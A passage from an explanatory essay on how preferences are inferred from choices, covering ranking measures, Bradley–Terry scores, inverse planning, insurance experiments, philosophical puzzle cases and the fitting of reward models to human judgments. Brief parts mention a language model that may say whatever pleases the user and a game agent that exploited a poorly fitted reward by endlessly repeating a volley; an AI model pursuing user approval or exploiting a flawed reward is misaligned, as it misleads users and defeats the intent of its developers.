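| Read, walk, scroll | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Scroll, read, walk | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The ranking walk, read, scroll fits best, contradicting 11 of the 30 choices. It goes against the narrowest of the three majorities and agrees with the other two. But if Mara had scrolled instead of walking on one more occasion, this ranking and the runner-up would have tied at 12 contradicted choices each.

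*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) extends this kind of count to choices among more than two options. For each choice, its "swaps" measure counts the available options that a ranking places above the chosen one. The best-fitting ranking is the one with the lowest total, after weighting each count by how often that choice occurs. For pairs, this is the same as counting contradicted choices. But suppose Mara could walk, read or scroll, and she scrolled. The ranking walk, read, scroll puts two options above scrolling, so her choice counts as two swaps. If she had read instead, it would have counted as one.

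An older measure, which the economists Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, is the smallest number of choices we would have to throw out to make the rest consistent. It counts those two lapses as equally bad. Apesteguia and Ballester think that picking the worst option is a more serious departure from a preference than picking the second best, and that a measure of misfit should reflect this. Other economists have measured misfit in money, by calculating how much of a shopper's budget we would have to take away before her purchases stopped contradicting each other. That isn't much help with Mara, because her options are all free, and even a shopper may not value the most expensive item most.

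The main argument for the swaps measure is a theorem about when it recovers the true ranking of someone who sometimes chooses by mistake. If, for every pair of options, she chooses the better one more often than the worse one when both are available, then her true ranking has the fewest swaps. To prove this, note that any other ranking must have two neighbors in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects the swap count only for choices in which she picked one of the two while both were available. Since she picked the better one more often, the exchange lowers the total, and repeating the step eventually produces the true ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester show that several standard models of error meet the condition, including the trembling-hand model, in which a person occasionally picks an option by accident, and the model in which random noise disturbs her valuation of each option.

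Mara's record doesn't meet the condition for any ranking, because her majorities run in a circle. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether the ranking walk, read, scroll is correct. With only ten choices per pair, someone who has a true ranking could still produce a circle by chance. Or Mara's tastes may really be circular, in which case there is no true ranking to recover.

The condition can also fail for someone whose ranking is consistent. Suppose Mara would always rather walk, but walking rarely occurs to her when her phone is beside her. She then picks the best of the options that come to mind, which usually don't include walking. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge that the swaps measure can go wrong in such cases and suggest a generalization that treats some options differently from others. An interpreter would need to know something about Mara's attention to use it sensibly.

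Economists who distrust these methods can decline to rank options when the evidence conflicts. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed placing one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Mara has chosen every option over every other at least twice, so this rule gives her no ranking. Its advantage is that it doesn't require treating any of her choices as a mistake, but for most real people it would rank very few options.

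### Fitting scores

We can fit the Bradley–Terry model to Mara's thirty choices instead of ranking her options. Developers fit the same model to people's judgments when they train a reward model.

Mara's scores are r(walk), r(read) and r(scroll), and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). The model predicts that in ten choices between walking and reading, she will walk 10 × σ(r(walk) − r(read)) times on average. Setting the derivative of the log-probability of her choices with respect to each score to zero shows that each option's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number. Walking won 8 times against reading and 4 times against scrolling, for a total of 12. Reading won 2 + 7 = 9 times, and scrolling won 3 + 6 = 9 times.

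Only differences between scores matter, so we can set reading at 0. Reading and scrolling have the same number of wins, and each faced the same opponents equally often, so scrolling must also be at 0. The condition for walking is then

20 × σ(r(walk)) = 12

so σ(r(walk)) = 0.6 and r(walk) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. The same reasoning applies to any record in which every pair comes up equally often. The model ranks the options by total wins and ignores which opponents they beat.

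On the Bradley–Terry fit, Mara likes walking best and is indifferent between reading and scrolling. The swaps measure uses the same thirty choices but puts reading above scrolling, because she chose reading in 7 of the 10 choices between the two. The Bradley–Terry model also gives scrolling credit for doing well against walking, which exactly cancels its losses to reading.

Neither method fits Mara's choices well. The Bradley–Terry scores predict that, in ten choices per pair, she picks a walk over reading 6 times, a walk over scrolling 6 times, and reading over scrolling 5 times. The actual counts are 8, 4 and 7, so each prediction is off by two. The predictions make her record only about 1.5 times as probable as coin flips would.

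It may seem that the swaps measure makes no predictions at all and so avoids this kind of test, but one can turn it into a model too. Suppose Mara has a fixed ranking and goes against it with the same probability ε in every choice between two options. A ranking that contradicts k of her thirty choices then gives her record a probability of

ε^k × (1 − ε)^(30 − k)

As long as ε is below one half, this is highest for the ranking with the smallest k. So for pairs, counting contradicted choices is right if people slip equally often however much they care about the difference, and the Bradley–Terry model is right if they slip more often when the options are close. With ε at its best-fitting value of 11/30, the constant-slip model makes Mara's record about twice as probable as the Bradley–Terry model does. With only thirty choices, this is weak evidence for constant slips. The Bradley–Terry assumption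 seems more realistic in general, since few people slip as often when choosing between a good meal and a stale biscuit as between tea and coffee.

Choosing between the two ways of counting therefore partly means choosing between two accounts of how Mara makes mistakes. An interpreter can test these accounts with more data, for example by checking whether she is more consistent when the stakes are higher. But such a test requires some independent idea of what the stakes are for her.

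### Inferring goals and beliefs together

So far, Mara has known exactly what she was choosing. But when Nora took a detour to the bookshop, the interpreter knew neither her beliefs nor her desires. Cognitive scientists handle such cases with Bayesian inverse planning. It reverses planning, which goes from beliefs and goals to actions, by starting with the actions and working out which combinations of beliefs and goals would have made them likely.

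Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used short animations to study how people infer preferences from behavior. In one, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it to the far side of a building, where there is a second parking spot he couldn't see before. He finds a Lebanese truck there, turns round and goes back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be there, although it never appears.

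A small version of the calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose the student values Lebanese food, his least favorite, at 0. He values his favorite, which is either Korean or Mexican, at 10 and the other at 5. Walking around the building subtracts 1 from the value, and so does walking back. Before he looks, he believes the chance that the Mexican truck is in the far spot is either 90 percent or 10 percent, with the remaining probability on the Lebanese truck. We start by treating all four combinations of favorite and expectation as equally likely.

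If he prefers Mexican food and expects to find it, the expected value of walking on is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) − 1 = 8.4, while stopping at the Korean truck is worth 5. To allow for error, inverse planning usually assumes that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. With the same σ as before, he walks on with probability σ(8.4 − 5) = 0.968. Once he sees the Lebanese truck, going back is worth 4 and staying is worth 0, so he goes back with probability σ(4) = 0.982. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the two, 0.950. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

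| Favorite | What he expects in the far spot | Chance of doing what he did | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Probably Mexican | 0.950 | 68.7% |
| Mexican | Probably Lebanese | 0.194 | 14.1% |
| Korean | Probably Mexican | 0.119 | 8.6% |
| Korean | Probably Lebanese | 0.119 | 8.6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Each combination started with a probability of 25 percent, so we only have to divide its entry in the third column by the column's total, 1.383. The student's walk raises the probability that he both wanted and expected Mexican food from 25 percent to nearly 69 percent. It is easier to infer the desire and the belief together than to infer either alone, because a student who wanted Mexican food but didn't expect to find any would have had little reason to look.

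Baker and colleagues compared a fuller model of this kind with viewers' ratings of what the student wanted and believed. The model matched the ratings of his desires more closely than those of his beliefs. This is evidence about how people interpret one another, and an interpretationist needs a further argument to draw conclusions from it about what makes an interpretation correct.

The method nonetheless has a lot in common with Lewis's. Expected utility connects the student's attitudes to his movements and leaves room for error, as Lewis's principles of fit do. The interpreter's starting probabilities serve the same purpose as the principles of humanity. If the table included a row in which the student hoped for a truck full of mud, we could give that row a prior probability of one in a billion, and his walk would do little to raise it. But someone has to choose those starting probabilities,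 and they can't work them out from the walk itself.

### Agents and mechanisms

Inverse planning assumes that behavior comes from a planner, but with enough ingenuity one could also find goals for a thermostat or a falling stone. Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance is appropriate when it predicts well for the effort it takes. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a probability. They describe a "device" by how its inputs lead to its outputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve in its environment. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behavior alone, how likely a system is to be one or the other, and illustrate the method with objects moving around a small grid.

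Suppose an object moves left or right along a row of 25 squares. If it is an agent, it has a target square and moves toward it 90 percent of the time. Each square is equally likely to be the target, so "heading for square 13" starts with a probability of 1/25. If it is a simple device, it tends to move either right or left, also 90 percent of the time, and each tendency starts with a probability of 1/2. We release the object several times at the left end and watch it move to just short of square 13. "Heading for square 13" and "tends to move right" predict these moves equally well, so the starting probabilities favor the device by 12.5 to 1.

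Now we release it at the right end as well, and it again ends up around square 13. A tendency to move right can't explain that. A more complicated device still could, if it had a built-in table with a preferred direction for each of the other 24 squares. But there are 2^24 such tables, or almost 17 million, and only 25 possible targets. If each table is equally likely at the start, an agent heading for 13 is about 670,000 times more probable than the one table that imitates it. The moves are equally probable on both hypotheses, so the advantage comes entirely from the agent's shorter description, as it did with Dennett's real patterns.

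Observing the object only from the left would have given the wrong answer. This is a reason to take seriously Lewis's demand that an interpretation should fit what Nora would do in situations that never arise. Someone who has seen her only on evenings when the phone was within reach can't easily tell whether she prefers scrolling or habitually picks up whatever is nearest.

More recent work measures degrees of goal-directedness instead of sorting systems into two classes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some amount of error, than by assuming that it acts at random. For two options, a perfectly predictable pursuit of the goal scores 1 bit per decision and a coin flip scores 0. Nora scrolls on 70 percent of her evenings, so if the goal we try is scrolling,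 her score is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

That score is low, even though she scrolls more than twice as often as she reads. The score also depends on which goals we consider. If "picking up the phone" counts as a goal in its own right, someone who does it every evening out of pure habit gets the full 1 bit. To distinguish a habit from a goal, the interpreter would need to look at what happens when the phone no longer leads to anything Nora might want.

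In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a language model uses its abilities when given a task. They estimated those abilities from smaller subtasks and found that most of the models they tested fell short of what they were capable of. In that study the goal is already known, whereas the interpreter of Nora or Mara has to work out what the goal is.

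### Lotteries and insurance

Economists have used this sort of reasoning to say that people chose wrongly by their own standards. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, Harrison and Ross (2023) take their approach from Dennett. They argue that real choices are too inconsistent and noisy for every choice to reveal what the person wanted. The economist should use the best available models to attribute preferences and beliefs to a person, work out what these would lead her to choose, and compare that with what she chose. In their introduction to *Models of Risk Preferences*, they count a choice that agrees with the attributed preferences as a welfare gain for the person and one that goes against them as a loss.

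The leading application is to insurance. In *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, Harrison and Ng (2016) object that most economic studies of new insurance products, particularly in developing countries, judge a product by how many people buy it. If we assume that people buy insurance when it is good for them and not otherwise, we can never discover that anyone was wrong to buy it or turn it down.

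*Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences* (Gao, Harrison and Tchernis, 2020) reports an experiment with 111 subjects. Each subject first made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries with known probabilities, which the experimenters used to estimate that person's attitude to risk. Each subject then decided 24 times whether to buy insurance. The subject had a sum of money and faced a known chance of losing part of it. The insurance covered the loss in full, and the experimenters varied its price and the size of the loss.

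In a simpler example than Harrison and Ng's, a woman has $20 and faces a 10 percent chance of losing $15. If her utility is the square root of the amount she ends up with, going without insurance has an expected utility of 0.9 × √20 + 0.1 × √5 ≈ 4.25. A guaranteed $18.05 would have the same utility, so she should be willing to pay up to $1.95 for insurance. She gains 15 cents if she buys it for $1.80 but loses 55 cents if she buys it for $2.50, which Harrison and Ng would call a mistake.

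Whether a policy is a good buy for her depends on how we estimate her attitude to risk. Someone who doesn't mind risk should pay no more than the average loss of $1.50, so even the $1.80 policy is a bad buy for him. She might instead value money in proportion to its amount but give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. If she gives a 10 percent chance of loss the weight of a 20 percent chance, the insurance is worth $3 to her. Economists call this kind of model rank-dependent utility, because an outcome's weight depends on where it ranks among the others.

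Harrison and Ng report that subjects gave up a striking amount of expected benefit by making the wrong decision about insurance. They also found that the number of people who bought insurance was a misleading guide to whether it benefited them. Any count of mistakes warrants some caution, because it can change with the estimation method.

Gao and colleagues demonstrate this with the same data. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the numbers that make a subject's choices most probable. It produced no estimate for 9 of the 111 subjects under any of the models Harrison and Ng considered, and it failed for another 22 with the most general model. Gao and colleagues used a Bayesian method that starts from the pattern in the whole group and adjusts it to each person's choices, which gave an estimate for everyone. They could compare the two methods for 80 people, and for 9 of them the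 estimate changed from a utility function that favors risk to one that disfavors it, or the reverse. With the Bayesian method, estimated gains and losses of more than $5 from the insurance decisions almost disappeared, and losses of up to $1 became more common.

For one subject, maximum likelihood indicated a strong taste for risk combined with extreme pessimism about probabilities. The Bayesian method indicated a slight dislike of risk and mild pessimism. The two descriptions imply roughly the same overall caution, because the taste for risk and the pessimism in the first largely offset each other, but they imply very different values for insurance. This is Mara's problem in a real experiment, and here the estimates are also used to judge a separate set of decisions.

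Harrison and Ng had also sorted subjects into those who weighted probabilities and those who didn't show statistically significant signs of it. According to Harrison and Ross, simulations by Brian Monroe show that this sorting can considerably change the estimated gains and losses, though it affects their size more than whether they are gains or losses. Someone may fail the test for probability weighting only because her choices are noisy. Harrison and Ross now recommend the more general model for every subject, unless the economist has a specific reason to judge people by the simpler one.

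Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this whole style of welfare economics. They say economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to strip away the shell's errors to find out what the inner agent wants. But suppose people in a cafeteria take whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. It's far from clear that either choice involves an error of reasoning, or that someone with unlimited attention and self-control would choose the same food in both arrangements. If correct reasoning doesn't produce one stable preference, there may be no inner preference for the economist to recover.

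Interpretationists can reply that they don't need an inner agent, because on their view the preference belongs to the whole person. In *Varieties of paternalism and the heterogeneity of utility structures* (2017), Harrison and Ross argue that the more precisely economists specify a preference, the less plausible it is that the person has it consciously in mind. A square-root function of money can describe how a person deals with risk even if she never thinks of her utility that way. The economists also don't assume that her preferences satisfy the standard theory of rational choice, since under rank-dependent utility she can weight probabilities in ways that are inconsistent with that theory.

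This is a good reply to the charge that economists have invented a hidden person, but it doesn't fully answer the example of the cafeteria. Gao and colleagues note that buying insurance in the experiment is formally a choice between a safe lottery and a risky one, so apart from the wording it is the same kind of task as the lottery choices. If a subject takes risks in one task and avoids them in the other, the experimenters count the insurance decision as the mistake. They could instead have estimated her preferences from the insurance decisions and found mistakes in the lotteries, or concluded that she values being insured in a way she doesn't value safety in a gamble. There are more lottery choices, which makes them a better basis for estimation but not more representative of what she wants. The experimenters could learn more by showing her the calculation and asking whether she regrets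 buying the policy.

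## Do speech and inner states count as well as choices?

If the experimenters asked a buyer whether she regretted her insurance policy, her answer would give them evidence that isn't in her choices. A brain scan might give them more. Interpretationists have to say which of these facts an interpretation must fit, and critics have tested their answers on imaginary people and machines whose behavior doesn't seem to match what they want.

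### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in its Place" (1993), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio within his reach, but not in order to hear anything. Quinn used the case to argue that a bare disposition to do something gives a person no reason to do it. Many readers also conclude that the man doesn't want the radios on. If they are right, anyone who infers his preferences from his behavior will get them wrong.

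Interpretationists can reply that we should look at what else the man would do. Someone who wanted radios on would plug in an unplugged one, buy batteries, and object when a friend switched one off. If this man would do none of that, "his hand goes out when a radio is near" predicts his behavior as well as attributing a desire to him would, and is simpler. *On Desire 2018. Part 07* (2018) gives a version of the story in which a chip in the man's head makes him reach for the switch, and he hopes no radio will be nearby. He would presumably cross the street to avoid an electronics shop, which is strong evidence against a desire to have radios on.

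But suppose we add the missing behavior, so that the man plans his weekends around radios, talks his way into strangers' houses to reach them, and says he wants them on, though he still gets nothing out of it. Lewis's principles of humanity create a presumption against such an odd basic desire, but this much behavior outweighs it, and an interpretationist has to accept that he wants the radios on.

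Hedonic theorists think the man still lacks something that desire requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe this view in *AI Wellbeing* as the claim that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so. They object that a person could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. This objection seems right, and it makes the interpretationist's verdict easier to accept. Once the man organizes his life around radios, it is hard to say what it would mean for him not to want them on.

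Appeals to what someone would do need care, because a change in the situation can also change what he believes. In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling toward another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. His second choice is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his last is to stop. To check how he ranks the last two, we might imagine a barrier that keeps him from changing lanes. But the barrier would also keep the other cyclist from going round him, so he would stop. That doesn't show that he prefers stopping to continuing on the actual path, which has no barrier. An interpreter who follows Lewis's condition of fit avoids this mistake, because she updates Karl's beliefs before predicting his choice.

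### A machine with an answer for everything

Looking at more behavior doesn't help us judge the intelligence of a machine that Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He uses it to argue that intelligence depends on how a system processes information internally. The machine's programmers have listed every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side talks sensibly. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

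His example is about intelligence, but we can adapt it to preferences. Suppose the programmers kept only conversations in which the machine steers the talk toward chess and away from gardening. Whatever anyone types, the machine behaves like someone who would rather discuss chess. Yet it seems wrong to say that the machine prefers to discuss chess, because it only looks up the next line.

One reply is that no such machine could exist. If a person makes 30 remarks in an hour and could choose each from 1,000 possibilities, the list has to cover 10^90 sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, but it isn't obvious that our concept of preference has to give an answer about a machine that large. Elliott reports that Lewis thought everyday psychology leaves many philosophical puzzle cases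 unsettled, because nobody needs to prepare for cases that will never arise.

An interpretationist who does want to answer could accept that the machine prefers chess. This is a good interpretation by Dennett's standard of economy, since a few words about chess replace an enormous list. But they would then have to accept that a lookup table has preferences.

Alternatively, interpretationists could add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher William Child between pure interpretationism, on which fitting an interpretation is enough to have beliefs, and supplemented interpretationism, on which the system must also meet some background condition. For example, the system might have to work out its responses instead of retrieving them. But then two systems with exactly the same behavior could differ in whether they have preferences, which concedes Block's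 main point.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. This would be the easiest reply for an interpretationist, if the difference in behavior is real. One possible difference is that the machine can't comment on who has just walked into the room, because the programmers finished its list before the conversation began. But Block's defenders could connect a camera and make the list longer, and the machine would still be taking its replies from a list.

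### Spartans and a monk

Hilary Putnam asked in the 1960s whether someone could have a mental state that never shows. He imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but have trained themselves not to wince or groan, and then a stricter community whose members won't even admit that pain exists. People in pain normally prefer that it stop, so we can suppose these Spartans have that preference too but never act on it.

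The usual reply is that the Spartans also care about honor. Someone who is in pain but thinks groaning disgraceful will keep quiet. An interpreter could look for situations in which honor isn't at stake. For example, if a Spartan has to carry one of two equally heavy loads and only one presses on a wound, choosing the other may show that she is in pain, even if her face doesn't show it.

Putnam can stipulate that the Spartan hides her preference there as well. Block's distinction between dispositions and capacities suggests a further reply. We describe a disposition by saying what someone would do in response to various inputs, and a capacity by also mentioning her internal states. For example, a Spartan who would groan if she were hurt and had stopped caring about honor has the capacity for pain behavior, even if she lacks the disposition. But this reply explains her preference by what she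 would do if her values were different, which assumes that something in her would stay the same while her values changed. Interpretationists who give this reply are already relying on her inner states. If they won't rely on them, they have to say that a Spartan whose preference could never show doesn't have it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) described a Zen monk who has beliefs but is indifferent to everything. Ramsey's method can't measure his beliefs because he doesn't prefer the novel to the magazine, so he is indifferent between the two gambles on the coin whatever probability he gives to heads. Davidson's formula also fails, because it divides one desirability by another and the monk's are all 0. Elliott (2019) reports in *Betting against the Zen Monk* that many philosophers have concluded from such cases that we shouldn't tie degrees of belief closely to preferences.

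Asking the monk whether he expects rain tells us what he believes only if he has some preferences, and the example requires that he have none. If he answers truthfully when he could lie or keep silent, he seems to prefer telling the truth. A monk who really has no preferences has no motive to answer, and we have no reason to treat anything he does say as a sincere report.

The monk is less of a problem for interpretationism about preferences than about beliefs. To find out whether he is indifferent or would rather sit on his cushion than do anything else, we could carry him into the garden. He will walk back if he prefers the cushion and stay if he is indifferent. So his lack of preferences can show in his behavior, even though his beliefs can't.

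### The smoker who says she wants to quit

Ruth smokes twenty cigarettes a day and tells everyone she wants to quit. An interpretationist counts her statement as evidence, just like her smoking, because talking is also behavior. There are at least three ways to interpret her. We could trust her choices and conclude that she prefers smoking. We could trust what she says and treat her smoking as a habit that persists despite her preference. Or we could attribute two desires to her, one to smoke and one not to have that desire. Harry Frankfurt made the last option familiar in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which discusses an addict who hates his addiction.

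The three interpretations explain Ruth's behavior so far about equally well, but they predict different things.

| | Trust her choices | Trust her words | Two desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why she smokes | She prefers it | Habit | Her craving wins |
| Why she says she wants to quit | To avoid a lecture | She prefers quitting | She dislikes her craving |
| If someone reminds her of her plan as she lights up | She smokes | She stops | She usually smokes |
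| If a free pill would end her craving | She refuses it | She takes it | She takes it |

Trusting her choices is the simplest interpretation, but we then have to explain away much of what she says, and it fits poorly if she would take the pill. Trusting her words treats her smoking too much like an accident. The third interpretation passes both tests, but it adds an extra desire, and we can't infer from it alone which outcome she prefers. Perhaps she prefers to smoke the next cigarette and also prefers to be a non-smoker next year. She can have both preferences because they concern different outcomes.

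An experiment in the Philippines came close to testing people like Ruth. In "Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is", Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a urine test after six months. Eleven percent of the smokers who received the offer opened an account, which someone who simply preferred smoking would have no reason to do. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and a surprise test after a year still showed the effect. If the offer made a difference only to those who accepted it, about 27 percent of them (3 divided by 11) quit because of the account. For these people, a desire to quit predicted something that their record of smoking didn't. The 89 percent who declined are harder to interpret, because someone who badly wants to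 quit but expects to fail has good reason not to risk her money.

A more recent study, "Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media" by Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), compares what people engage with and what they say they want to see. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each user, largely to increase clicks, likes and replies, with the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Among political tweets, 62 percent of the algorithm's selections expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest tweets. When asked, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets.

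The users' words aren't necessarily a better guide to their real preferences than their clicks, since people may tell a researcher that they want less anger because they think they ought to. But clicks can be misread too. Someone who replies angrily to a tweet has chosen replying over scrolling past, which isn't the same as choosing to see the tweet. Engagement is evidence about a preference only once we know what the person was choosing between and what she believed about it. The same applies to Nora, whose evenings on the phone and complaints the next morning are evidence on slightly different questions.

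### Why Karl might want fame

Lewis came to think that inner states matter in their own right. According to Elliott, Lewis wrote in a 1991 letter that his "Radical Interpretation" had been "too behaviouristic". The paper had grown out of a conversation with Davidson, and Lewis thought he had conceded too much common ground. He also called himself a "robust realist" about beliefs and desires, meaning that they are inner states that cause behavior.

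On his considered view, we work out Karl's mental states in three steps. First, we list the typical causes and effects of mental states according to everyday psychology. A desire for fame, for example, typically makes people seek attention, enjoy praise from strangers and envy celebrities, given suitable beliefs. Because mental states are described partly in terms of one another, we have to define them all together. Next, we look for physical states that have roughly these causes and effects in most people. A rough match is enough because everyday psychology may be wrong about some details. Finally, we check which of these physical states Karl is in.

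Suppose a brain state S plays the role of a desire for fame in most people. Karl is in S, but because of a quirk of his brain, S never leads him to seek attention or enjoy praise. Considering only Karl, the best interpretation wouldn't include a desire for fame. Lewis says Karl may have one anyway, since he is in the state that is a desire for fame in human beings. Lewis had already said in 1966, for a similar reason, that a totally paralyzed man can be in pain.

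If Nora had an inner state that represented scrolling as better than reading but never affected her behavior, Davidson and Dennett would have to deny that it was a preference. Lewis could accept it as a hidden preference, as long as states of that type usually made people scroll.

The view easily handles a lone Spartan among ordinary people, but it has trouble with Putnam's community, where nobody's pain leads to groaning, so the state lacks its usual effects even in typical members. Lewis could count the Spartans as part of a larger human population, and Elliott notes that he included possible people with similar anatomy as well as actual ones. But then whether a Spartan prefers her pain to stop depends partly on whom we group her with, which is odd. The monk is a different problem because Lewis usually assigned content to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, and no typical person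 has the monk's system. To say that the monk shares our belief that it will rain, Lewis would need to pick out that belief as a separate part of the system, and he thought everyday psychology gives little guidance on how to do so.

Elliott doubts there is much point in asking whether Lewis still counts as an interpretationist, since philosophers use the word in so many ways. Lewis's realism is weaker than that of the philosopher Daniel Hausman. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman treats preferences as total comparative evaluations, meaning that a person ranks options by everything that matters to her. Like Lewis, he thinks her choices depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences.

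The two views disagree about what makes something a preference. For Lewis, a state counts as a preference because of its place in the best overall scheme for interpreting human beings. A realist who starts from the person's own evaluation can say that even this scheme might be wrong about what she prefers. This position has the advantage of respecting the idea that Ruth's comparison of smoking and quitting is her own, however anyone might interpret it. But the realist still has to explain what makes one of Ruth's brain states an evaluation of smoking rather than of something else, and any plausible explanation will probably mention what the state typically does.

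### Reading a language model from both sides

Researchers can observe much of a person's behavior but only a little of what goes on inside. They can, however, record every internal calculation of a language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then hold conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein use this access in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* to compare interpretationism with representationalism, the view that beliefs and desires are inner representations with the right causal roles.

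There is fairly good evidence that models represent things internally. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second, simple program to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and it got only 1.7 percent of the squares wrong. But representing the board isn't enough for a desire to win, because a desire also has to guide what the system does.

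In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was recognizably Robespierre. As far as they can tell, nobody had used that name for him before, so the model can't have copied the connection from a human writer, as a photocopier or Block's machine would. The simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. That explanation also predicts how the model would answer new questions, such as whether Marion Starlight trained as a lawyer. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that interpretationism is true, but they conclude that anyone who gives it some credence should take the example as some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

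Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious obstacle is instability, since a small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a new agent with its own goal, such as writing a poem or winning at chess. The other is that the model may always have the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it. The second reply explains almost any answer a model could give, so behavior alone is unlikely to confirm it. Researchers would have to find something inside the model that represents what the user wants, and show that changing it changes the answers.

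Some software agents come closer to having an identifiable desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters in a simulated town, each of which combines a language model with a written record of its goals and memories. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the whole town and asked residents what activities they would like. An interpretationist would attribute the goal to the character because it makes sense of these conversations, and a representationalist can find it written in a file. Unlike the radio man, the character also adjusts its plans to what it learns.

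In "Utility Engineering", Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the preferences of language models directly. They made models choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers, using a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Larger models answered more consistently, with fewer cycles like Mara's, and a simple program could partly predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than lives in others.

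Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticized this kind of inference in "Randomness, Not Representation", finding that models' apparent values changed considerably with the format of the question. The ranking of lives depended on forcing the model to pick a side, since GPT-4o tended to treat the lives as equal when it had that option. This doesn't refute the finding that larger models are more consistent, and newer models may be steadier than the ones in either study. But a utility function that fits forced choices well may describe little beyond those choices. The internal evidence doesn't settle this either, because a model can carry information about its likely answer without that information causing the choice.

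On Lewis's view, Karl can want fame without showing it only because he is built so much like everyone else. This view is difficult to apply to a language model because it is unclear what the model's kind would be. If the kind is all the copies of one model, they share the same internal states with the same effects, so a state cannot have a role in the kind that it lacks in this model. If the kind is language models in general, separate training runs can produce quite different internal states, so there may be no common state to identify with a given preference.

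## Can a learned reward model be wrong about such a preference?

It may seem that only a mentalist can say a reward model gets someone's preferences wrong, because interpretationists hold that preferences are whatever the best interpretation assigns, and a reward model is itself a kind of interpretation. Its scores are supposed to make sense of what people chose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe the learned reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments".

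A reward model is rarely the best interpretation of a person. The best interpretation has to fit everything she does and says and, on Lewis's view, also what she would do. Developers fit a reward model to a sample of her judgments, and they decide beforehand how people make mistakes. Because the evidence and assumptions differ, the reward model and the best interpretation can rank options differently. When they do, the interpretationist has to accept the best interpretation's ranking and conclude that the reward model is wrong.

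A reward model can be wrong about a preference, but it doesn't have to be, even when it is fitted to a very limited sample. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game player, and said which clip was better. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. With 700 answers per task, robots trained on the fitted reward model did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward.

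### Evidence the model never gets

Some errors are due to chance. If a rater would choose one answer over another 60 percent of the time, she still has a 17 percent chance of choosing the other one more often in ten comparisons. Collecting more comparisons solves this problem.

Comparisons don't help if they all come from the wrong situations. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every comparison at the start of training, when the game player was still moving mostly at random. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A program answered the comparisons in this test using the game's real score, so the failure didn't come from careless or deceived judges. The reward model had learned nothing reliable about the kind of play that the player later discovered. Collecting new comparisons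 throughout training largely prevents this, because people can judge the new behavior.

A reward model also usually has no data on the rest of what the person does and says. When we fitted scores to Nora's thirty evenings, scrolling came out 0.85 ahead. Suppose the best interpretation still puts reading first, partly because of her complaints. Data from another three hundred evenings with the phone beside her would only make the model more confident that scrolling comes first. Her developers could try to include the complaints, but the Bradley–Terry model takes only choices between options as data, and a complaint isn't one. Someone would have to decide which choice a complaint is equivalent to, and that already takes substantial interpretation.

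### The wrong account of mistakes

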